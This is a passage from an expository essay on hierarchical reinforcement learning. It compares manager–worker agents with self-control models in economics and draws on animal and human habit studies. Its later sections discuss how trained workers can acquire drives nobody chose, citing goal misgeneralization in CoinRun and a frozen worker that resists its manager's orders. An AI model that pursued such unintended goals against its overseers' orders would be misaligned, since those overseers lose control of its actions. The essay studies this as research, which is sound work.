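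Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduced two terms that describe this gap. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The hierarchy in the example, leaving the room and then going to the target, allows both routes. The hierarchically optimal policy therefore takes 9 steps, while the recursively optimal policy takes 13 because the worker's own reward stops at the door.

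Dietterich's example uses a similar pair of rooms, and he fixes the problem by giving the doors different values. Each door's value should equal the reward the robot can still expect after going through it. With a penalty of 1 per step, the value is −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one.

| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the target | 10 | 4 |
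| Total steps | 13 | 9 |
| Worker's reward if the doors have equal value | −3 | −5 |
| Worker's reward with the corrected door values | −13 | −9 |

When trained on the corrected reward, the same worker takes the far door. A bonus of 3 for the far door would also be enough from this spot, but not from everywhere in the room. If the worker started 1 step from the near door and 5 from the far one, it would still take the near door and need 11 steps in total, although the route through the far door takes only 9. With the corrected reward, the worker makes the best choice from any starting point.

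But someone has to know these values. Dietterich describes a method, which Dean and Lin published in 1995, that starts with guesses and improves them by solving the whole problem repeatedly. It reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the problem without a hierarchy. A more practical option is to give the manager several versions of the order, each with different door values, and let it learn which works best. The manager could also simply name a door. Dietterich notes that the problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one way, and he thinks this is why earlier researchers hadn't noticed it.

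*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) discusses another repair, including the relevant facts, such as the robot's destination, in the subtask. The worker can then learn to use different doors for different destinations. The assigned reward must also depend on the destination, because a worker rewarded only for leaving quickly has no use for the information.

Designers often accept the four extra steps of the longer route because they get a skill they can reuse for any destination without training the worker again.

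### When obedience looks like conflict

Mis-set goals can produce behaviour that looks very much like a struggle. Dietterich imagines a small change to his two rooms. The left-hand worker finishes when the robot leaves the left-hand room. Suppose the designer lets the right-hand worker finish when the robot either reaches the target or leaves the right-hand room. From most places in that room, a door is closer than the target, so each time the left-hand worker takes the robot into the right-hand room, the right-hand worker takes it straight back, and this goes on forever.

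Both workers are doing exactly what they were trained to do, and neither is rewarded for undoing the other's work, although someone watching the robot might think that two parts of it wanted opposite things. The designer can fix the problem by changing one line so that the right-hand task counts as complete only when the robot reaches the target. Dietterich says such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

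The near-door worker is a harder case because it resembles Fudenberg and Levine's short-sighted doer. Both the worker and the manager count steps, but the worker leaves out those beyond the door. Unlike a planner, the manager has no control cost. It only has to change the door values, and the new reward no longer favors the near door.

Dietterich's own system is slightly less tidy, because the penalty for each step comes from the outside reward and the designer adds the door values to it. The worker therefore has a reason to prefer short walks whatever it is ordered to do. But the manager has the same reason, so this is hardly a rival preference. The door values just make the worker count the steps it had been leaving out.

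The near-door worker already does its task perfectly, so more practice can't improve it. Training may even have made the robot slower. An untrained worker that picked a door at random and walked straight to it would need 11 steps on average to reach the target, while the trained worker always takes 13. A worker with no preferences of its own can therefore fail for reasons other than "learning error." It may have learned everything it could from its reward, and the remedy is then to change the goal.

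Someone testing for a rival preference could easily be misled here. Bolting the near door would save four steps on every run, however long the worker had trained, and one would expect a lasting benefit from commitment if the worker had a preference of its own. But if the manager ordered the worker to leave by the far door and rewarded it for doing so, a worker trained to follow such orders would go straight there, and the bolt would save no steps.

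## Workers given a reward or a horizon of their own

Some designers don't limit a worker to pursuing what its manager assigns. They let the worker earn the outside reward directly, give it a shorter horizon than the manager's, or build a program from several parts, each with its own reward. A part of such a system can do exactly what its training rewards and still act against the rest of the program.

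### A worker that also earns the outside reward

Dayan and Hinton hid the outside reward from their workers. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind describe a "softer approach", in which the worker maximises

outside reward + α × assigned reward.

The designer sets the weight α, and the values tried were between 0 and 1. The manager's goal is a direction in which the situation should change, not a place to reach. At each step, the assigned reward measures how closely recent changes have followed that direction, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for a perfect match.

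A worker with this reward can gain by disobeying bad orders. In the earlier parcel example, the robot that strayed past the desk lost 2.65 of assigned reward and brought in an outside reward of 1. If the worker also earned that 1, it would do better by straying whenever α was below about 0.38. The manager would benefit too, since it had sent the robot to an empty spot. So sharing the outside reward can lead the worker to disobey the manager's orders while still serving the manager's goal.

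Vezhnevets and colleagues note that the manager and worker can have different discount factors, which lets the worker be "more greedy" while the manager takes a long-term view. For Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with lethal traps and very few rewards, they used 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. For their main comparison on other Atari games, they fixed the worker's discount factor at 0.95 and gave the manager either 0.95 or 0.99.

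FeUdal Networks did well for its time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a program without separate manager and worker levels needed more than 300 million training steps to clear the first room and made no further progress until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks cleared the room, which is worth 400 points, in under 200 million steps and went on to score up to 2,600.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a purely feudal version, whose worker earned only the assigned reward. It beat the other altered versions but did worse than the full system, and they conclude that the worker benefits from receiving the outside reward too. The best balance between the two rewards, set by α, varied by game. A high α went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, while the best value in some other games was below 1. These tests support giving the worker a share of the outside reward, but they don't show whether the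 worker's shorter horizon helped.

### One point now or two points later

Suppose a robot can collect 1 point now, which ends the run, or 2 points in 20 steps. Its worker's discount factor is 0.95 and its manager's is 0.99. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.72, to the worker and 2 × 0.99²⁰, or about 1.64, to the manager. The worker therefore takes the 1 point now, although the manager would wait for the 2 points.

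| Discount factor | Value of 2 points in 20 steps | Longest wait for 2 points that beats 1 point now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 1.64 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 1.96 | 692 steps |

With the settings for Montezuma's Revenge, both levels would wait 20 steps, and they would choose differently only for waits between 69 and 692 steps. Whether they conflict therefore depends on the task as well as the two numbers.

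To change the worker's choice, the manager has to make up the difference of about 0.28 between 0.72 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the assigned reward comes all at once with the 2 points, it has to be at least 1.58, because the worker discounts it and then counts only half. If it comes at each of the 20 steps, as it does in FeUdal Networks, about 0.044 per step is enough. Since the assigned reward can be as high as 1 per step, a manager could change this worker's choice even with an α of 0.03, but not with one of 0.02.

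The worker resembles the doer in Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model. That doer also looks some way ahead but discounts more heavily than the planner. The model's μ would be 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The control cost of waiting would be g × 0.28, so a planner would insist on waiting only if g was below about 2.2 and would otherwise let the doer have the point.

A FeUdal manager never makes this trade. It loses nothing by assigning reward, but it can't decide to offer more, because its goal vectors all have the same length and the designer sets α. If α is large enough, the worker waits and the manager gives up nothing, like a planner at g = 0. If α is too small, no goal the manager can set will stop the worker, which is more like the infinite control cost that Fudenberg and Levine associate with addiction. Neither case matches the positive but finite control cost that their saver faces for most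 of life.

The pair can still break a plan in a familiar way. A hundred steps before the choice, the worker discounts both rewards so heavily that the difference of 0.28 has shrunk to less than 0.002. If the robot could choose at that stage, an immediate bonus of 0.1 would be more than enough to make the worker choose the 2 points, but the same bonus would be too small once the single point is within reach. A robot that can revise its choice would therefore set off for the 2 points and then take the single point instead. The robot as a whole reverses its ranking even though neither level does, since each has a constant discount factor. A manager that could make the single point unavailable in advance would have good reason to do so, and the worker would have little incentive to resist.

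All this follows from the design, but it is less certain that it happened in the games. Vezhnevets and colleagues compared scores and did not measure how often the worker abandoned a goal for quick points. They did run something close to a reassignment test in Seaquest, a submarine game, where they took single goals that the manager had produced and held each one fixed for a whole game. Different goals sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it swim up for air, so the worker's behaviour clearly depended on its goal. But they had built the worker so that it couldn't ignore the goal altogether, and a worker that generally follows its goal might still abandon it when points are nearby.

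### Later versions of the mixed reward

Designers still use this arrangement. *HERAKLES* (2025) includes an implementation of FeUdal Networks with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 and a weight of 0.5 on the assigned reward. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System*, use a mixed reward to dispatch parcels. Their manager decides whether a drone or a ground vehicle should take each order, and the workers score the possible matches between orders and vehicles. Each worker earns the shared outside reward, which is meant to tie its choices to the final result, plus a bonus for using the kind of vehicle the manager chose or a penalty for using the other. A worker might therefore override the manager's choice of a drone, but because the formulation has a single discount factor, it has no built-in bias toward quick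 deliveries over a better long-run total.

In *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023) add the outside reward at every level as a safeguard against the same problem of mis-set goals. Levels in the middle of a hierarchy can settle into poor behaviour if they earn only the reward assigned to them.

In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025) take the outside reward away from the workers again. Each worker's reward is higher when the level above it does better than that level's learned value predicted. They prove that such rewards stay aligned with the outside task, and they warn that badly specified rewards for the middle levels could make sub-managers compete with one another. A designer can therefore reward a worker for its manager's success without giving it the outside reward directly. It is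 less clear what a separate, shorter horizon would add.

### Parts that each expect to be in charge

In another line of work, no manager sets goals. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) divide a program into subagents, each with its own reward. Each subagent learns a value for every action, and an arbitrator adds up the values for each action and takes the one with the highest total.

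The difficulty lies in how the subagents learn those values. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be told with food and water. Suppose a robot has one part that earns 1 for reaching food and another that earns 1 for reaching water. Reaching either one ends the run, and both parts have a discount factor of 0.9. The food part's value for staying put one step is 0.9, calculated as if the robot will go for the food next. The water part's value is calculated as if the robot will go for the water.

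| Action | Food part's value | Water part's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The robot stays put, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it stays put again. Laroche and colleagues compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between eating and drinking. The donkey is stuck on a tie, which a coin toss would break, whereas the robot is stuck because two forecasts, each reasonable alone, can't both come true.

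Russell and Zimdars traced the trouble to Q-learning, in which each subagent values an action on the assumption that it will choose all the later ones. They replaced it with Sarsa, which learns from the action the whole program actually takes next. If the robot would go to the food on its next turn, staying put is worth 0.9 to the food subagent and nothing to the water subagent. The total is 0.9, so going straight to the food is better. With Sarsa, the program reaches the best policy for the summed reward. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works only if the subagents' rewards are on comparable scales.

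Laroche and colleagues saw the deadlock in Pac-Boy, a maze game with two ghosts and up to 75 pieces of fruit. They gave each possible fruit position its own part. When the discount factor was 0.9 and each part's values were calculated as if that part would choose every later move, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. When the values were instead calculated from the moves the whole program would make, it played almost perfectly. Laroche and colleagues prove that this correction leads to the best policy if every part receives the full state of the game, but not if each part receives only a portion of it, as in Pac-Boy.

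Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also cured the deadlock, because waiting was no longer worth much. In the food and water example, staying put would be worth only 0.8 in total. Impatience is thus the remedy here, whereas in the planner–doer models it is the cause of the trouble. (It was a fragile remedy. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the impatient parts could no longer detect distant fruit, and the version that predicted the joint behaviour did better.)

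The doer in Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model makes a similar mistake when it judges its prospects as if nobody would restrain it later. In both cases, correcting the forecast doesn't change the underlying preferences. The water part still gets no reward when the robot goes to the food. Learning from the joint policy removes the error about who will be in control, but the parts' rewards still differ, and the arbitrator settles that difference by adding the parts' values.

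Adding the parts' numbers favors whichever part has the larger ones. Simpkins and Isbell tested this with a simulated rabbit that has one part for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Multiplying the wolf-avoiding part's reward by 10 made the rabbit perform clearly worse, although that part's ranking of actions hadn't changed. They therefore gave the arbitrator its own reward, for eating and staying alive, and let it learn which part should act in each situation. This rabbit did about as well as the original, and the change of scale didn't affect it.

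Simpkins and Isbell use voting theory to justify giving the arbitrator so much power. If the parts are voters and there are at least three actions, no voting rule can meet every reasonable condition for fairness, such as following unanimous preferences and never letting one voter always win. Simpkins and Isbell give up the last condition and adopt a "benevolent dictator", which Isbell and two other researchers had proposed in 2006. The arbitrator is somewhat like a planner, because it pursues the good of the whole with parts whose preferences it didn't choose. It controls them by deciding which one acts, which is closer to imposing a rule than to inducing guilt.

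### A separate learner for each need

Inner conflict might also be useful. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner with a team of four in a simulated grid with four resources. The program had an internal level for each resource, like blood sugar or body water, that rose when the program was near that resource and otherwise slowly fell. It had to keep all four levels close to 5. Because the resources were in different places, looking after one need meant neglecting others.

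The single learner received one reward that combined all four needs. In the other program, each need had its own learner and its own reward, and the program took the action with the highest total value across the learners. Both programs observed the same things, had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, and used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues had chosen because it suited the single learner best.

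The single learner did better the longer it spent trying random actions at the start. The team needed almost no such period and still matched or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues explain that each part also gains experience when another has more influence over where the team goes. When the thirst part has more influence, for example, the hunger part learns about places it would never have chosen to visit.

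Halfway through training, they fixed one of the levels at 20, so the program could no longer change it. The single learner then had trouble keeping the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover, while the team was almost unaffected. Some of this difference may come from the formula for the combined reward, which takes the fourth power of each need's distance from its target, adds these up and takes the square root. If the other needs are on target, reducing one need's distance from 2 to 1 earns a reward of 3. Once another need is stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement earns the single learner about 0.03, though it still earns 3 in the team. A single learner with a different formula might have coped better.

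The team's parts used Q-learning, which Russell and Zimdars had found worked worse than Sarsa. The low discount factor probably reduced this problem, as it did in Pac-Boy.

A longer study from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in various environments. Again the teams explored without outside prompting and adapted better to change, and they also kept working well as the number of needs grew. The study suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. The simulations show that a divided learner can have advantages, but the same advantages may have evolved in other ways, and the descriptions people find natural may not match how their brains work.

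The idea has since entered the wider literature on bodily needs, including the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) reports a related result with robots that must avoid getting in each other's way. The usual reward in these experiments aligns each robot's interest with the swarm's. When the researchers replaced it with a selfish reward based only on the robot's own collisions, an ordinary learner did much worse, but a modular one performed as well as before. The researchers can't yet explain this, but it is a reason not to infer from separate rewards alone that a system will work badly.

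### Whether a designed conflict counts

The systems with one part per need contain what McIntosh called incoherent purposes, since their parts favour different actions at the same moment. But self-control also requires a plan that someone endorses and may fail to keep. In Dulberg and colleagues' team, all four parts are equally short-sighted and the arbitrator only adds up their outputs. The team is like a person who is hungry and thirsty at once, which can be unpleasant but isn't weakness of will. Simpkins and Isbell's arbitrator does have its own objective, but when it overrules a part, it loses only what that part would have contributed to that objective.

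The impatient FeUdal worker is a much closer match. The manager didn't set the worker's discount factor or its share of the outside reward, and can't change either. With a small enough α, the worker takes the single point whatever the manager orders, so it fails the reassignment test. Removing that point would be worth about 0.64 to the manager, and further training under the same settings wouldn't reduce that benefit. These are signs of a rival preference, even though the worker and the manager are both rewarded for points.

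A person with a self-control problem sides with her planner, but a designer who wants a high score need not favor the manager. In Frostbite, Vezhnevets and colleagues got by far their best results when the manager was as short-sighted as the worker, and in Seaquest and Breakout a single-level program with a discount factor of 0.95 did best. A designer may keep a short-sighted worker because it is useful, whereas a saver's planner cannot get rid of its doer even when the doer is no help.

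The designer can also end the conflict by raising the worker's discount factor to 0.99 and retraining the worker, which would make it wait for the 2 points without any assigned reward. Retraining is necessary because changing the discount factor alone doesn't alter the policy the worker has already learned. A planner can't do this to a doer, nor can the manager do it to the worker, so the analogy breaks down only when the designer is included.

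## How a worker could acquire lasting drives

By design, the worker in FeUdal Networks earns part of the outside reward and has a shorter horizon than its manager. A worker could also acquire a preference that nobody chose. Even if its designers rewarded it only for reaching the manager's goals, it might keep pursuing something else after training ends.

That alone wouldn't show that the worker has a drive, because mistakes can last too. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who, perhaps thinking about his research, heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovations. When he notices, he goes to an open one instead. His habit has outlasted its purpose, but he doesn't want to be at the closed door. If he did, he would look for a way to reach it.

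A drive is a tendency to pursue an outcome. We would therefore expect a worker with a drive to reach the outcome skilfully, to find another way when the usual one is blocked, and to keep pursuing it when the manager orders something else. A worker with a lasting error may also ignore orders, but we would not expect it to look for another way when blocked. Training could produce either, and most of the evidence on how it might do so comes from animals and small simulations.

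### Stored values that outlive their purpose

Hungry rats can learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. In a devaluation experiment, researchers then make the pellets unappealing by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. They put the rats back with the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rats can't learn anything new during the test. After moderate training, rats press much less if the pellets have been devalued. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that after very long training, rats keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

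In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explained this by proposing that the brain has two ways to value an action. One predicts what the action will bring and values it by that outcome. If pressing the lever brings a pellet and the pellet is now disgusting, pressing is worth nothing. The other looks up a stored number that summarizes how rewarding pressing has been in the past. If that number is 0.9, it includes no record that the reward was pellets, so it stays at 0.9 when the pellets are spoiled.

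In their model, the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Looking ahead makes better use of a few experiences, because one new fact immediately changes every estimate that depends on it. But each step of looking ahead adds some error, however long the rat has practised. Stored values take longer to learn but are easy to recall, so with enough training they become the more certain estimates for actions some way from the reward.

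The model also fits two exceptions to the loss of sensitivity after long training. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods still respond to spoiling, because their experience is spread over more actions and the stored values remain uncertain. Rats also seem to keep adjusting how they approach the food tray, which is only one step from eating, though Daw and colleagues consider this evidence less persuasive. Brain damage can impair one of the two systems without the other. Rats with damage to one region keep adjusting to spoiled food despite overtraining, while rats with damage to another fail to adjust even after moderate training.

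The overtrained rat keeps pressing because its estimate of what pressing is worth is outdated, not because it still wants the pellets. That estimate would normally fall if the rat kept pressing and getting nothing. This is a lasting error, and the maze agent made the same kind when it kept searching the goal's old location.

Workers are prone to such errors because many of them act entirely on stored values or a stored policy and can't look ahead. A change of orders need not cause an error, because the order is one of the inputs they use to look up a value. Errors can arise when something changes that isn't reflected in the inputs. If the ground outside the east door has become a building site, a worker with no information about this will go there exactly as before.

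### Trying to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed to produce it in five experiments. In one, people pressed keys to earn M&M's or popcorn and then ate as much as they liked of one of the two. Those who trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

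People in these experiments still pressed somewhat for rewards they were supposed not to want, which is consistent with a habit. De Wit and colleagues also note that the training may have been too short. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from a different test. People first earned coins by pressing a key when a shape appeared. The rule then changed so that they would earn more by not pressing. In the first of three experiments, they had practised with one shape in four times as many blocks as with another, but their pressing fell from roughly 0.9 times a second to under 0.4 for both shapes. The other two experiments also found no effect of extra training.

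Some apparent habits may be preferences that the experimenters failed to remove. A person who has eaten plenty of popcorn may go on earning it to eat later. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) therefore used money, and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour (40 of the 52 with long training and 31 of the 55 with short training). Those who adjusted less tended to say that they still liked the reward that now cost them money. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and the researchers hadn't planned all of these analyses in advance. But the result shows why persistence alone isn't enough to tell whether someone is acting on an outdated value or still wants the reward.

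Habits do appear when people have to hurry. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had 22 people practise matching symbols to keys for four days, then swapped the keys for two of the four symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new keys in about 44 attempts, compared with 40 without the four days of practice. But when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to respond, they often pressed the old keys. Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the old response is ready first and a more suitable one replaces it if there is time.

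Replacing the old response may take more effort when the habit is stronger. *Neural dynamics of covert habit activation and control in humans*, a preprint from November 2025, followed people for 14 days and found that suppressing stronger habits took more of a certain type of brain activity. That looks a little like a control cost, although a change in brain activity doesn't measure how much utility anyone gives up. In people, then, the stored response seems to be mostly a fast default that a slower process can override. A worker with only a stored policy has no slower process to override it.

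### Responses that reward doesn't control

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some failures at the animal-training company run by Keller and Marian Breland. The Brelands used food to train pigs and raccoons to pick up large coins and put them in a bank. According to a psychology textbook page from Macmillan, the pigs sometimes pushed the coins about with their snouts instead, and the raccoons rubbed them together in their paws, as these animals do with food. Animals in such experiments often learned the task and then got worse at it, even though this lost them food.

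Practice should have corrected an ordinary error, so something else was competing with what the animals had learned. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) built a reinforcement learning model of this competition in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*. Their main example is a pigeon that sees a key light up shortly before food arrives. Pigeons peck such a key even if pecking has no effect on the food. They continue, though less often, when the experimenter withholds the food every time they peck.

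In the model, the pigeon can peck or hold back. Holding back earns 1 and pecking earns 0, and the pigeon learns both values correctly. It also learns v, the average reward it gets when the light comes on. Pecking then receives an extra push in proportion to v, because pigeons approach things that predict food. A weight, ω, between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this built-in push relative to the learned values. Once learning has settled, the score for holding back exceeds the score for pecking by

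(1 − ω) × 1 − ω × v.

The larger this difference, the more often the pigeon holds back. Since holding back always earns 1, v is also the share of trials on which it does so. With the setting Dayan and colleagues use for how strongly the better score wins, the equation gives these results:

| Weight of the built-in response (ω) | Trials on which the pigeon holds back and eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
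| 0.2 | 95% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

At ω = 0.8, the pigeon goes without food most of the time, even though it has learned which action brings it. It still eats sometimes, because if it stopped, the light would no longer predict food and the push would disappear.

They also simulated an agent walking to food in a small maze while a light that it associates with food shines elsewhere. At a low ω, it mostly reaches the food without trouble. At moderate values, the light captures it from some starting points, and at high values, from almost anywhere in the maze.

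So a conflict very like a failure of self-control can arise inside reinforcement learning. Dayan and colleagues deny that it requires two sets of goals. In their account, the learned and built-in systems both value food, but the built-in one can pursue it only through a few rigid actions, mainly approach and withdrawal. They cite an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which chicks had to run away from food to get it and could not learn to do so. Running toward the food wasn't a skilful pursuit of it, because it took the chicks further away.

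The pigeon has a fixed bias towards pecking, which is hard to classify as either a learning error or a rival preference. More practice doesn't correct it, but the pigeon doesn't prefer pecking to food either. In the common form used earlier, where the lower level maximises B(a) + M(a), the bias still belongs in B because the upper level didn't put it there, so B can include something much simpler than a desire.

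A designer could easily build a bias of this type into a worker, for example by making a robot always turn towards bright objects to help it explore. An ordinary feudal worker has no such protected response, because learning can alter any part of its policy. Animals got theirs from evolution, so some outer process might give a worker one too.

### Inner rewards chosen by an outer process

Evolution shapes what an animal finds rewarding rather than rewarding each useful act, and the animal then learns from those inherited rewards. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether programs could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their simulated creatures inherited a fixed network that rated its situation as better or worse, and a second network that chose actions and learned from those ratings. The world gave the creatures no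 rewards; some survived and reproduced, and others died. Populations that combined learning and evolution lasted longer than populations with either alone.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto later did something similar by direct search in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They tried many inner rewards on a learning program and kept the ones that led to the best scores on an outer measure. In one test, a simulated animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Its score counted only the time it spent not hungry, but the best inner rewards took account of thirst as well as hunger.

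Suppose someone moves this animal to a place where it can eat whether or not it is thirsty. It will still go out of its way for water, because its inner reward makes water worth having. If its old pool dries up, it can learn the way to a new one. More practice will make it better at finding water, whereas practice would make it worse at this if it were going for water by mistake.

This way of giving a worker a drive has the clearest result. An engineer who tests a hundred reward formulas on a worker and keeps the one that produces the most deliveries is running a small version of the same search. The winning formula might include a bonus for keeping the battery full because that helped in the test building. The worker will then pursue a full battery wherever it goes, even though the manager didn't set that goal and the engineer may never have thought of it as one.

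This is less mysterious than a drive with no apparent source, because anyone can read the reward formula. It also differs little from the mixed rewards that designers openly give workers. A drive is harder to detect when it appears in the trained policy but the reward formula looks sound.

### A goal that fits only the training

The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the program still jumped skilfully over the obstacles to the end, often without collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common.

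The reward was correct, since the program received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor either goal.

This looks more like a drive than the rat's pressing does, because the program reached the end of levels it had never seen, with obstacles in new arrangements. Still, it may only have learned to run right and avoid obstacles, not to seek the end. Testing it on a level where the character must go left to reach the end would help show which it learned. CoinRun also has no manager, so the program wasn't ignoring any order.

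In a later experiment there was an order to ignore. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an agent made of two networks, a default policy and a control policy that can override it. The agent's objective is

reward − λ × (complexity of the default + deviation from the default),

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The agent does best if the default is simple and covers most situations, so that the control policy seldom has to depart from it.

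Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent to walk to one of two places in a grid, with a cue showing which one. One place was the target more often than the other. The control policy and the default policy both received the cue, but the default policy learned to ignore it. With both policies in place, the agent went to the place the cue showed. When the researchers removed the control policy, the agent went to the more frequent target whatever the cue showed.

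The default therefore fails the reassignment test, consistently heading for one particular place from various starting points. We don't know whether it would find a new route if someone blocked the old one, so it might still be closer to the professor's habit than to a drive.

The complete agent also has something like a control cost. Suppose the default turns west at a junction nine times in ten. The formula gives a deviation of about 0.1 if the control policy always turns west there, and 2.3 if it always turns east, because the default turns east only one time in ten. The agent loses λ times the deviation whenever it overrides the default. In another task, it chose work that required it to override the default less often, much as people avoid situations that require self-control.

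The researchers wrote the penalty for deviating into the objective, so the experiment doesn't show that control costs arise spontaneously. It does show that training can determine which tendencies there are to control, because nobody specified a preference for the more frequent place.

### When a manager can only give orders

If training leaves a worker with a drive, whether the worker then conflicts with the manager depends on what the manager can change.

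Suppose a worker robot carries parcels from the post room to a desk, and can go through the hall in 6 steps or the gallery in 10. Its assigned reward is −1 for each step until it reaches its ordered destination. The gallery was usually the better route in the building where it trained, and the robot still acts as if taking the gallery earned a bonus of 6 on any order. It therefore values the hall at −6 and the gallery at −10 + 6 = −4, so it takes the gallery.

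A manager that can reset the worker's reward and keep training the worker can easily solve the problem by adding slightly more than 2 to the reward for using the hall, with no control cost, as in the pure feudal design. Ordinary training may be enough by itself. If the worker tries both routes often enough, its learned values will reflect that the gallery brings no bonus.

Now suppose the worker is frozen. A new reward then has no effect on it, because reward affects behaviour only through learning. The manager can still choose among the orders that the worker has learned to follow. (A manager that directs a pretrained language model is often in this position.)

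One option is to break the journey into shorter legs. If the manager orders the robot to a spot three steps down the hall, the direct route is worth −3 to the worker. The route through the gallery is 13 steps round the loop and is worth only −7, even with the bonus. The robot therefore goes straight there, and a second order takes it the remaining three steps to the desk in the same way. If stopping for each extra order takes as long as 3 steps, the trip takes as long as 9 steps instead of 6, and the extra time is a control cost.

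| Worker's bonus for the gallery | Extra orders needed | Control cost | Steps by the hall | Manager's best choice | Steps saved by locking the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Hall, 9 steps | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 12 | Gallery, 10 steps | 4 |
| 16 | No number is enough | No finite cost | None | Gallery, 10 steps | 4 |

With a bonus of 10, the legs have to be shorter, so the manager would need more orders and does better to let the worker take the route it prefers. With a bonus of 16, shorter legs wouldn't help, because the worker would walk all the way around the loop even to reach a spot one step away. In every row, the manager would benefit from commitment, and because the worker is frozen, that benefit doesn't shrink with practice.

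The argument that a worker's failures are only errors therefore does not hold here. The worker has learned to carry out orders and can use the hall, but it has a baseline that its manager didn't set and must give something up to overcome. This is true whether the baseline began as an outdated value or as a true drive, though a drive would be harder to deal with. If the gallery door were locked, a worker with a drive to be in the gallery might look for another way in, while a worker with an outdated value for the gallery would do nothing special.

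The power to set rewards doesn't always solve the problem either. In Dayan and colleagues' pigeon model, better food gives the pigeon more reason to hold back, but it also strengthens the urge to peck by making the light a more attractive signal. At ω = 0.8, multiplying the value of the food by ten would reduce the share of trials on which the pigeon holds back from 38 to about 27 percent. Larger rewards help only when ω is below two thirds. Above that, the only remedy within the model is to lower ω, and Dayan and colleagues suggest that doing so may be part of what people call the will.

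### Whether further training removes the drive

One objection is that a drive like this couldn't last long. If going through the gallery wastes four steps on every trip, the worker loses reward by doing so, and training reinforces whatever earns more reward. On this view, a lasting drive means that training stopped too early.

That is often right. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by adding a few levels in which running to the end didn't earn the reward. But this works only if training continues and the drive reduces reward in the situations that training includes. If the hall is always blocked in the training building, a bonus for the gallery doesn't reduce reward there, and even ten times as much training won't remove it. In Moskovitz and colleagues' agent, longer training even made a rewarded action more persistent after the reward stopped depending on it, because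 the default had time to learn it.

A drive may also keep the worker away from the experience that would correct it. A worker that always takes the gallery never finds out how short the hall is, which is one reason designers make learning programs try random actions. The pigeons and the Brelands' animals show that a tendency can survive continued training, even when it loses the animal real food, if learning can't alter it. A fixed inner reward would survive too, since it is the measure of success in the worker's learning.

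The evidence here can't show how common such drives are in trained workers. CoinRun and the two-place grid are simple cases that researchers arranged so that two goals would be easy to confuse or one would be much more frequent. When a manager sets many different goals during training, its worker has fewer chances to learn to pursue one of them regardless of which goal is set. Training on varied goals in varied buildings should therefore make lasting drives less likely, but it can't cover every building.

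### Self-control or a dispute with an employee

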